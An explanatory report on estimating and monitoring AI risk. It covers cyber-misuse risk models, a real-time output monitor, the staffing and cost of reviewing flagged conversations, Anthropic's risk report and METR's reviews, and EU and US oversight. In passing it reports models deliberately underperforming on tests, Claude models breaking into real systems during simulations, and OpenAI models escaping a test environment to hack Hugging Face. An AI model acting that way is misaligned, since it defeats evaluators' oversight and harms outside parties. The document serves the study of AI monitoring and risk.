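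SaferAI uses benchmarks as key risk indicators because they are cheap and allow comparisons between models. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI, would be more informative, but they are expensive and the models they test soon become obsolete.

In the fifth step, experts link the indicator to the factors. They imagine a model that solves a given benchmark task more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at anything harder, and estimate each factor for attackers who have that model. They do this for about five tasks of rising difficulty. Each expert gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value is in that range. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and the analysts use the revised answers.

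Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the factors. It picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

A hypothetical example shows how the factors compound. Without AI, 200 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000, for a total of $2 million a year. Experts judge that a model with a certain score would raise these figures to 250 groups, 16 attempts, 3% and $60,000. The total would then be $7.2 million a year, 3.6 times as high, although none of the factors doubles.

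### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. In seven, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The estimates rose significantly again for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks used, Cybench and BountyBench. All four factors contributed. Neither unskilled nor highly skilled attackers consistently gained more.

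Nine cybersecurity experts took part, but they estimated only one of the nine scenarios. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and security. For estimates at scale, the team used language models playing the roles of security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The human estimates were very uncertain, and experts differed widely in how sure they were of their own ranges. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. The spread also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI, whose release decisions matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

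The language models estimated probabilities close to those of the human experts but often estimated much lower quantities, so their estimates of total risk were also lower. The gap widened as the tasks got harder. The models also gave narrower ranges, which does not show that they were more accurate. In another check, estimates based on Cybench and BountyBench differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, but two consistent estimates can share an error. Several characters played by one model probably share more errors than nine people do. If a provider replaced its human panel with language models between two assessments, its estimated risk could fall even if nothing else had changed.

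### Why a doubling can disappear

Suppose analysts know each of four factors to within a factor of 3 either way, with 95% confidence. If the errors are independent and lognormal (normally distributed on a logarithmic scale), they partly cancel, and the error in the product is

exp(√4 × ln 3) = 9

A best estimate of $1 million a year therefore comes with a range from about $110,000 to $9 million. If one factor doubles, the best estimate becomes $2 million, with a range from $220,000 to $18 million, which mostly overlaps the old one. If a new panel makes the second estimate independently, that estimate has a one-in-three chance of being lower than the first, despite the doubling. The second estimate would have to be about 22 times the first before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference.

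Analysts can do better by re-estimating only the factor they think has changed, because the errors in the other three then cancel out of the comparison. But changes are still hard to track if that factor is known only to within a multiple of 3. The new estimate would have to be 4.7 times the old one to be distinguishable from estimation error, and if the true value doubled, the new estimate would still be lower than the old one about one time in five.

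The provider of the invented assistant can estimate risk more precisely, because it can count conversations exactly. If it knows each of the other three factors to within a factor of 3, its risk figure is accurate to within a factor of 6.7. Knowing the failure rate exactly would reduce that only to 4.7. Suppose the provider knows that 1,000 failures occur each day, and estimates that 1% of them cause harm, at an average cost of $2,000. The expected harm is $20,000 a day, but the true figure could be from about $4,200 to $95,000. Even perfect detection, labelling and forecasting would not narrow that range, because it comes from uncertainty about how often failures cause harm and how much the harm costs.

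Even so, if the provider found that the failure rate had doubled, and had no reason to think the other factors had changed, it could conclude that the risk had doubled too, without knowing how large the risk was before or after.

Errors with a common cause do not cancel out. If all four estimates were too low by a factor of 3 for the same reason, their product would be too low by a factor of 81. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* identifies under-elicitation as a likely common cause. Under-elicitation occurs when testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, or when the model deliberately underperforms, and it would lower every estimate that depends on the test scores. The risk models do not yet include the probability of under-elicitation, but SaferAI expects that it would outweigh any other parameter if they did.

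Multiplying best guesses also understates the risk. In the four-factor example, the mean is 1.9 times the median, because errors on the high side are larger in dollars than errors on the low side. A simulation accounts for this, but the SaferAI method still misses part of the tail because its ranges cover uncertainty about the average attack, not variation between attacks. If a few attacks cause most of the damage, the method probably underestimates the total, and SaferAI recommends modelling such extremes separately.

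### How an indicator goes stale

Linking the factors to benchmark scores is meant to save experts from redoing their estimates for every release. Once they have estimated the factors at five levels of ability, analysts can use a new model's score to estimate its risk. This makes updates fast, but only for changes that affect the score.

When the best models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it is saturated and no longer measures improvement. If two successive versions solve every task, the risk model produces the same estimate for both, even if the second is much more capable. SaferAI therefore uses only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. Replacing a benchmark requires new expert estimates, and the old and new series may not be comparable. Training on a benchmark's questions causes the opposite error, because the score rises without a matching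 rise in ability.

New tools can raise the risk while the recorded score stays the same. The score applies to a model with the software and computing time that the testers gave it. Attackers can benefit from improvements outside the model, such as better scaffolding, even when there is no new model to test. To account for them, analysts would have to rerun the benchmark with the best tools that attackers could plausibly have.

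Changes in the link between score and harm are the hardest to notice. The experts' answers depend on the defences they had in mind. The same score implies less damage if companies strengthen those defences, and more if more criminals learn to use AI. Similarly, if users came to trust the assistant more, the share of its dangerous answers that do harm could rise from 1% to 3%, which would triple its risk without changing its benchmark score or failure rate.

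The baseline also becomes outdated. As more attackers use AI, recent records contain fewer attacks made without it, so analysts have to rely on older records from when targets and defences were different.

### Treating risk as a hidden state

Banerjee and Raju would replace these occasional updates with one after every interaction. Their CENTRY design treats risk as a hidden state, which people can't observe directly but which affects things they can observe. One part of the state changes quickly and follows the current course of interactions. Three parts change slowly and represent the risks from the system's data, hardware and model.

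CENTRY starts with a prior belief about each part, which may come from documentation or earlier audits. It predicts the next interaction y_t, consisting of an input and the system's response, and then measures how improbable the actual one was:

surprise = −ln p(y_t | earlier interactions and interventions)

An interaction with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of 6.9. CENTRY uses each interaction to update its estimate of the hidden state, then converts that estimate into a risk rating for each component. High ratings lead to interventions such as switching to a safer model, limiting computing power or requiring human approval.

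Surprise doesn't measure harm. The exam-season surge in algebra homework would be surprising but harmless, and dangerous advice given at a steady rate would soon stop being surprising. To connect behaviour with risk, CENTRY can train on a database of cases whose causes are known from experiments, audits or incident investigations. But experts may still have to assess the harm in those cases, which brings back much of the labelling that the design seemed to avoid.

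The paper proves many guarantees, each under stated assumptions. One concerns risk budgets, the maximum acceptable risk for each component. If CENTRY's estimates of the probability of exceeding a budget are well calibrated, and suitable interventions are available, all three components stay within budget for T periods with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest version allows each component a violation probability of δ/(3T) in each period. For 14 daily periods and δ = 5%, that is 0.12% a day. By the rule of three, confirming such a low rate from experience would take about 2,500 days without a violation, or nearly seven years, and would require knowing the true risk on each of those days.

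Another theorem gives conditions under which the ratings converge on the true risks. One condition is that CENTRY's estimate of the hidden state converges on the true state, so the theorem assumes most of what a user would want to know. Banerjee and Raju say that exact agreement should be "a validation target, not a default property".

They describe the division of risk into data, hardware and model sources as an operational convenience, and do not claim that behaviour alone can identify each source's effect. Suppose that contaminated data and a faulty model update would produce exactly the same pattern of bad medical answers. If CENTRY starts by treating contaminated data as twice as likely as a faulty update, it will still do so after a million conversations, because each conversation is equally probable under both explanations.

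When the components do leave distinct traces and only one has changed, the paper gives an upper bound on the probability of blaming the wrong one:

7 × exp(−d²/8)

where d is the size of the change divided by the standard error with which the interactions reveal it. The bound falls to 5% only when d reaches about 6.3. The actual error rate may be much lower, but nobody can rely on the guarantee for subtle changes.

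Besides the proofs, the paper contains an illustrative example, which can show how the parts fit together. A provider would also need evidence that the probabilities are calibrated for its own product, but it lacks the outcome data required to produce that evidence.

### Anthropic's rating and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is among the most detailed assessments of catastrophic risk that any AI company has released. It judges that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, was low as of 15 July 2026. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is small, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger.

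It also concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Individually, two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they do not all depend on the same assumption. For example, if models often recognise tests, both the current test results and the experience with earlier models could be weaker evidence. Anthropic lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of its case.

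METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They considered the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring seem weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

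The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions.

People can agree that a risk is "low" and still disagree about what happens next. The invented numbers below show two ways to arrive at the same risk. The chance of a catastrophe is the product of the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, the chance that it is capable of succeeding, and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it.

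| Reason the risk is low | Attempts it | Is capable | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if capability rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly alignment and safeguards | 0.1% | 50% | 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 |
| Mostly limited capability | 5% | 0.4% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 200 in 10,000 |

If the second explanation is right, a more capable model could raise the risk 200-fold with no change in its alignment or in the safeguards. METR previously relied in part on models' limited capabilities when it agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. This argument gets weaker with each new generation of models.

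Searches for misbehaviour can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which happened in January 2026 and was discovered only in August, when staff were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring about this kind of incident, but for about seven months any risk assessment at the company lacked a relevant event that was already in its records.

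ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, points out a similar delay. Anthropic revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons retroactively, after disclosing that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The earlier rating had therefore described safeguards that were partly missing.

A verbal rating can also stay the same when the risk rises. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors, and called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating itself stayed at "very low". By August, the rating for misalignment had moved from "very low" to "low", but a reader can't tell from those words whether the risk had grown by half or tenfold.

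According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. The risk is that AI speeds up research and development faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July. A threshold gives little warning if experts still can't agree months later whether a model has crossed it.

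### Numbers or words

Supporters of quantitative risk measurement point to aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Regulators can enforce a numerical limit like this, and engineers can calculate how much each component may contribute to it, which they can't do with a rating such as "low".

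Numerical estimates also make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that AI will increase annual damage tenfold and the damage barely changes, the analysts have to explain why, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues add that publishing each estimate lets experts find exactly where they disagree. The dispute over Anthropic's rating supports this, because if Anthropic and METR had each published estimates for the three factors in the table above, readers could have seen how much their estimates differed and what each expected from the next model.

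The argument for qualitative judgement is that some of the best evidence does not come as a number. This includes the unpublished examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring and the unease of OpenAI's staff before the sycophantic update. An expert can turn such evidence into a probability, but the probability may seem more reliable than the evidence behind it. SaferAI also does not claim that its method works for diffuse harms, such as bias or job loss.

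So far, little evidence shows that these estimates of harm are right. SaferAI hopes to test its models by registering predictions before uplift studies. It also expects some predicted effects to be large enough for security companies to notice in their records of real attacks. But AI capabilities and attack trends are both changing quickly, so it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular level of AI capability.

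At present, numbers are therefore more useful for the separate factors, and for comparing one version with the next, than for the total. When a decision depends on the total, the limit should apply to the upper part of the range instead of the best estimate. In the four-factor example, the best estimate is $1 million a year, but there is about an 8% chance that the true figure is above $5 million. A company that wanted to be 95% sure of staying within a $5 million limit would have to reduce the risk further or narrow the range.

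## The speed, staff and access that monitoring needs

A provider can stay within a risk limit only if somebody notices a problem in time to act on it. An AI system can write a harmful answer in seconds, so any safeguard meant to block it must work within seconds. A faulty update does more damage each day it stays in use, but a provider that notices within a few days can still go back to the old version. Revising the risk estimate with new evidence about how often failures cause harm, and how severe that harm is, takes weeks. These three jobs need different information and people, and a provider may do one well while neglecting the others.

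### Stopping a harmful answer while the model writes it

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a deliberately simple monitor for the fastest of these jobs in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A second model, the verifier, reads the output as it appears. After each step t, which may be a token, a step of reasoning or a whole reply, it produces a score s_t, its estimated probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold λ. If λ is 0.5 and the scores are 0.97, 0.93, 0.71 and 0.38, the alarm goes off at the fourth step. The system can then stop the answer, consult a stronger verifier or call in a person.

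A higher threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones. To choose it, the provider takes n conversations that people have labelled safe and finds a(λ), the share that would have set off the alarm at any step. It then picks the highest λ for which

[n × a(λ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false alarm rate it will accept. The added 1 counts the next conversation as a false alarm in advance, which guards against luck in a small sample. With 999 safe conversations and ε = 1%, at most nine may set off the alarm. This keeps the false alarm rate within ε on average over all the calibration sets the provider might have drawn. A stricter version replaces the left-hand side with an upper confidence bound, so that the limit holds with a chosen probability for the set the provider actually drew. It leads to a lower threshold and usually needs more labels.

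In the first experiment, the monitor tracked two models as they worked on mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The monitor kept false alarms within the limit and flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. More elaborate monitors, which run a sequential test on the whole series of scores, tended to catch more wrong solutions but much later.

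The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of statistics. With a verifier fine-tuned for that kind of data, the monitor caught nearly all the unsafe outputs in one set of harmful exchanges. With the general-purpose verifier Llama Guard, it caught fewer than 80% in longer conversations where people had tried to provoke a model. A verifier also adds a second round of computation at every step. The monitor can instead use the writing model's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, a verifier caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while token probabilities caught about half.

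False alarm rates like these would be too high for the invented assistant. Even at 5%, the lowest limit in the comparison with the free signal, the monitor would interrupt about 500,000 harmless conversations a day. Calibrating the monitor to a 0.1% limit requires at least 999 safe conversations, a number the experts label in a day. But the experiments do not show how many failures a monitor would still catch at that limit.

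The provider could instead limit missed failures by applying the same formula to unsafe conversations and choosing the lowest threshold that passes. To keep misses below 10%, it would need at least nine real failures. Random sampling finds one every ten days, so collecting nine would take about 90 days, during which the assistant would go through six versions. Testers could write examples, but the guarantee requires calibration conversations that resemble the ones the monitor will check. It can therefore also lapse when the assistant or its users change.

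### Why a real-time alarm is not a risk figure

The limit ε applies only to safe conversations, so it holds equally well for an assistant that fails once in 100 conversations and one that fails once in a million. The number of alarms depends on the failure rate, but also on the verifier's errors, which can change even when the failure rate doesn't.

Stopping answers also changes the failure rate the provider needs to measure. If the monitor stops 90% of the assistant's failures, users see one failure in 100,000 conversations instead of one in 10,000. The provider should use the lower rate in R_t, but it can't measure that rate with the verifier that stops the answers. Every failure that verifier flags has already been removed, so a count using the same verifier and threshold would be zero however many failures got through. The provider also never learns whether a stopped answer would have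 hurt anybody.

### How many people the flags would occupy

Suppose the provider gives up on stopping answers and grades each conversation after it ends. The grader described earlier produces about 10,900 flags a day. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each, the work takes

10,900 × 3 / 60 = 545 hours a day

or 68 people reading for eight hours without a break. Since only 900 of the flags are real failures, about 500 of those hours go to false alarms, and each real failure costs 36 minutes of reading. Covering weekends with people who work five days a week raises the team to 95. A second reader for every flag, which is a reasonable precaution when experts disagree as often as OpenAI's did, would double it.

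The team's size depends mostly on the grader's false positive rate. Halving that rate would cut the number of people needed each day to 37. At the 5% false alarm rate from the real-time experiments, reading every flag would take more than 3,100 people, so an alarm that sensitive can only trigger automatic responses.

Measurement needs far fewer people than intervention. Reading a random sample of 1,000 flags a day would take about 50 person-hours, or six or seven reviewers, who could then estimate the number of flagged failures to within about 20%. The provider needs to read every flag only if it wants to act on each one, such as by warning the user. Experts would still have to sample the unflagged conversations.

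### What automatic grading costs

The computing cost of grading is roughly the number of conversations times their average length in tokens times the price per token. Prices differ widely between models, so the table uses two assumed prices, $0.10 and $1 per million tokens. The assumed conversation length is ten turns of 200 tokens each. The table leaves out the cost of the grader's instructions and written verdicts.

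| What the grader reads | Tokens a day | Cost a day at $0.10 | Cost a day at $1 | Could stop an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% sample, after the conversation ends | 0.2 billion | $20 | $200 | No |
| Every conversation, after it ends | 20 billion | $2,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Every conversation, again after each turn | 110 billion | $11,000 | $110,000 | Yes |

Checking a conversation after every turn takes 5.5 times as much computation as checking it once, because the grader rereads the conversation each time. Storing the grader's earlier computation would remove much of the extra work.

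A 1% sample is useful for noticing a bad update, but only if the grader recognises the failures the update causes. The sample would produce about 109 flags a day, about nine of them real failures, and one reviewer could read them all in five and a half hours. If the failure rate doubled, confirmed failures would rise to about 18 a day, which should be noticeable within a few days.

Reading every flag is harder to justify. At an assumed $50 an hour, 545 hours of review cost about $27,000 a day, or $10 million a year. In the earlier example, the expected harm from these failures was $20,000 a day, though that estimate is very uncertain. A company that trusted it would conclude that full review costs more than the harm it could prevent. The company would also have to pay the reviewers itself, even though much of the harm falls on its users.

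### What practitioners find difficult

Many practitioners at the workshops held by Rao and colleagues described such problems. Several complained about the cost of thorough monitoring, which rises when a person has to check the results. One thought that customers would have to ask for monitoring before anyone had a reason to build it. Others pointed out that companies gain little from reporting incidents and may prefer to keep unflattering information private. Even willing organisations can be slow, and one attendee described waiting months for permission to run studies that were formally exempt from review.

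Attendees had trouble hiring qualified experts and training existing staff, and money alone does not solve this shortage. One warned that an organisation without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Experts also have few standards to work from. Attendees said it was often unclear what to monitor or how, and asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Teams calculate their metrics in different ways for different uses, which makes it hard to build one tool for all of them.

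Scattered logs also make monitoring harder. The invented assistant's model, filter, memory and search tool might run on different servers and keep separate records. If those records do not share an identifier for each conversation, an engineer who finds a dangerous answer may be unable to tell whether the model wrote it badly or the filter removed a warning. When staff use AI services through personal accounts, their employer has no log at all.

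Somebody must also have the authority to respond to an alarm. Attendees said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly, and asked who was responsible for fixing the problem. Delay in responding can cancel the benefit of faster detection. If the assistant's failure rate rose fivefold, each day of discussion would allow 4,000 extra failures. OpenAI was able to respond to the sycophancy problem within hours because it had a quick partial remedy and an earlier version to restore. A provider could decide in advance who may withdraw an update at night and how strong the evidence has to be.

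These are practitioners' views, and they do not show how common each problem is, because Rao and colleagues counted the comments in each category of monitoring but did not survey organisations to find out how many lack logs or staff. They worked from notes, without recordings. Some of the tools that attendees wanted in 2025 may now exist. Still, the complaints are specific, and those about logs and access fit what Anthropic later reported about its own faults.

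### Who can see what

No single party sees all four factors in R_t. The table shows a typical division, though one company may play several of these roles.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the model | Weights, training data, test results | How people use the model in other companies' products |
| Host, which runs the model on its servers | Number of requests and, if contracts allow, their text | What an application does with the reply |
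| Deployer, which builds the model into a product or service | Its own prompts, tools, customers and complaints | Unannounced changes to the model, other deployers' incidents |
| User | Their own conversation and what happened afterwards | Whether others had the same problem |
| Regulator | What companies publish, report or hand over on request | Daily traffic |

Suppose the pharmacy chain that uses the assistant for its help desk accounts for 5% of the conversations. Over two weeks, the assistant gives the chain's customers about 700 dangerous answers. If 1% of those do harm, about seven people are hurt. The provider may have all 700 answers in its logs but does not know who was hurt. The pharmacy may hear from some of the injured customers but does not know how many others received dangerous answers and were not hurt. To estimate h_t, somebody has to match the two sets of records.

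Privacy often prevents companies from sharing activity logs. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also forbid sharing. Removing names is not always enough, because the time and details of an incident can identify the person involved. Some providers publish only summaries of how people use their systems, which protects users better but loses detail. For example, a summary restricted to topics with at least 1,000 conversations a day would hide a dangerous pattern in questions about a rarely used drug.

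Asking users directly avoids some of these legal problems but creates a biased sample. Attendees expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were already unhappy. Such surveys would be especially poor at finding sycophancy.

The developer of an open-weight model can see almost nothing of what happens to it after release, because anyone can download it, alter it and run it on their own computers without sending the developer any information. A download count does not reveal N_t, because one copy may sit unused while another serves a million people. The developer also cannot withdraw a faulty version. If the invented assistant were an open model, its provider could release a safer version every two weeks and still not know how many people were using one from last year. One attendee described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Hosts and deployers can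 still monitor their own copies, but nobody is in a position to combine their data.

### What European law requires

*Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on European data protection law, explains that under the AI Act, an organisation using a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and tell the provider about serious incidents. The provider must then inform the authorities and fix the system. Data protection law adds duties that last as long as the organisation processes personal data. The text recommends studying logs and talking to the people who operate the system and those it may affect, since logs alone seldom reveal harm.

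As adopted in 2024, Article 73 of the Act gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The assistant's provider replaces its product every 14 days, so a report filed on day 15 could concern a version that nobody uses any more. The deadline also doesn't speed up discovery. Anthropic found one of its January 2026 incidents only in August, and a 15-day limit would have started then.

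Incident reports would not give a regulator a failure rate either. They cover some of the harm that companies learn about, but leave out failures that hurt nobody and the number of times the system was used. A rise in reports could mean that the system had become more dangerous, that more people were using it, or that companies had become better at reporting.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027, and the European Commission still has to publish guidance on the plans providers must make for monitoring after sale, according to a July 2026 timeline from FPF (2026), a think tank on privacy and technology. The high-risk rules would mostly not cover a general chat assistant. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the Act generally exempts testing before release, Uuk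 (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarising a New York Times investigation. That made it unclear how the law applied when OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Whether regulators can check

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and request corrections (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit responsible had 36 people when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) put the expansion of the office at 38 people, and the New York Times counted about 40 in its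 safety unit in September. By any of these figures, the unit is a little over half the size of the team that the invented provider would need to read one grader's flags.

A regulator could ask for a random sample instead of reading them all, and check whether its own experts agree with the company's labels. A small team could do this for a few products at a time. So far the office has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and how they had changed their practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

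The office still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). An open letter from civil society groups, summarised by Uuk, argues that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Martino Lena doubts that access would be enough, because developers would still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose those decisions. This objection is persuasive, because an inspector who sees every test result can still be misled if nobody has recorded which tests the company considered and dropped.

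National authorities, which will enforce many of the rules on high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

In the United States, some monitoring duties fall on federal agencies. Rao and colleagues refer to the continuous monitoring requirements in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. The memorandum covers the government's own use of AI, so it would not require the provider of a consumer assistant to monitor anything. Agencies may struggle to comply, since one paper in Rao and colleagues' review found that many lack critical capacity to oversee algorithms. A 2026 Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, argues that the government has to rebuild its expertise.

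The newest American commitments are voluntary for the companies. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date they are to announce a process for controls that check, among other things, that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board-level review by then.

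The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). None of the dated commitments sets a maximum failure rate or requires a company to estimate expected harm. Much will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, since unpublished examples lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

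Government testers could provide a second check, but their independence is in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally, although the centre is supposed to be independent. An auditor of the invented assistant would need a random sample of conversations, the experts' labels and a dated list of every change to the system. A team of six or seven could use these to recheck a day's sample of 1,000 flags by the following morning, but no team could verify the failure rate from the company's summary alone.

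## Why long-term effects of general-purpose systems resist evaluation

An auditor with the right records could recheck the invented assistant's failure rate overnight, but could not tell from those records whether people who use the assistant for years become lonelier, lose skills or find it harder to get a job. An assistant could have all three effects while answering every question correctly, so the failure rate f_t does not measure them.

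To measure long-term effects, researchers have to follow people who use a system and similar people who don't, and compare the two groups over time. General-purpose AI makes every part of that comparison difficult.

### Nobody has a full list of outcomes

A general-purpose assistant has too many uses for its makers to say in advance what it should do and which side effects to look for, as the makers of a drug can. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which the three largest categories were practical guidance, finding information and writing. Almost a quarter of the use fell outside all three.

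The effects may also have little to do with what people use the system for. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, 84% of whom used it most often for productivity, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and met more people in person, while their working hours did not change significantly. A study that measured only the speed and quality of their work would have missed these social effects.

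The same experiment found no significant effect on people's emotional state or on broader measures of wellbeing, so whether AI use appears harmful depends on which outcome the researchers choose. Measuring many outcomes brings back the problem of multiple testing, and correcting for 20 of them takes nearly twice as many participants. Researchers would still miss effects on outcomes they didn't think to measure.

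Companies have no standard list of what to measure. At workshops held by Rao and colleagues, attendees were still asking how to define "impact", and monitoring did not yet commonly include measures of human wellbeing.

### The system changes during the study

Researchers who followed users of the invented assistant for a year would be studying 26 versions. If version v is in use for a share w_v of the year and has an effect τ_v, and the effects simply add up, the study measures

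average effect = Σ w_v × τ_v

If a year-long study covers 26 versions of a system, and those in the first half of the year raise loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations while the rest have no effect, the study will report an average increase of 0.1, which is not the effect of any version. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the current version would be relying on an average over versions that have nearly all been withdrawn. Even this average is a simplification, because real effects may fade or build on one another, in which case the order of the versions also matters.

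The provider could compare two versions directly with an A/B test, but long-term effects tend to be small. If the old version raised loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and the new one by 0.15, a study with one measurement per person would need about 12,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The provider would also have to keep the old version running for as long as the effect takes to develop.

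Researchers can avoid the problem by freezing the model. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested five variants of one open model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the variants for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 people talked to one once. In the first session, people rated the warmer variants 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. A one-day test would have missed this decline, as well as people's growing attachment to the models. Over the four weeks they became sadder when conversations ended, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

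Freezing the model makes it clear what caused the result, but the products people use keep changing. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Their design partly addresses this problem because it tested five levels of warmth. Analysts can score a new model for warmth and estimate its likely effect from the results at those levels, much as they would use a benchmark score in a risk model. This works only to the extent that warmth determines the effect, because the estimate doesn't account for other changes, such as a better voice or a longer memory.

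### The control group disappears

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to repeat an experiment on programmers' productivity. In the original study in early 2025, experienced open-source developers submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR began a second round in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

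This time, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

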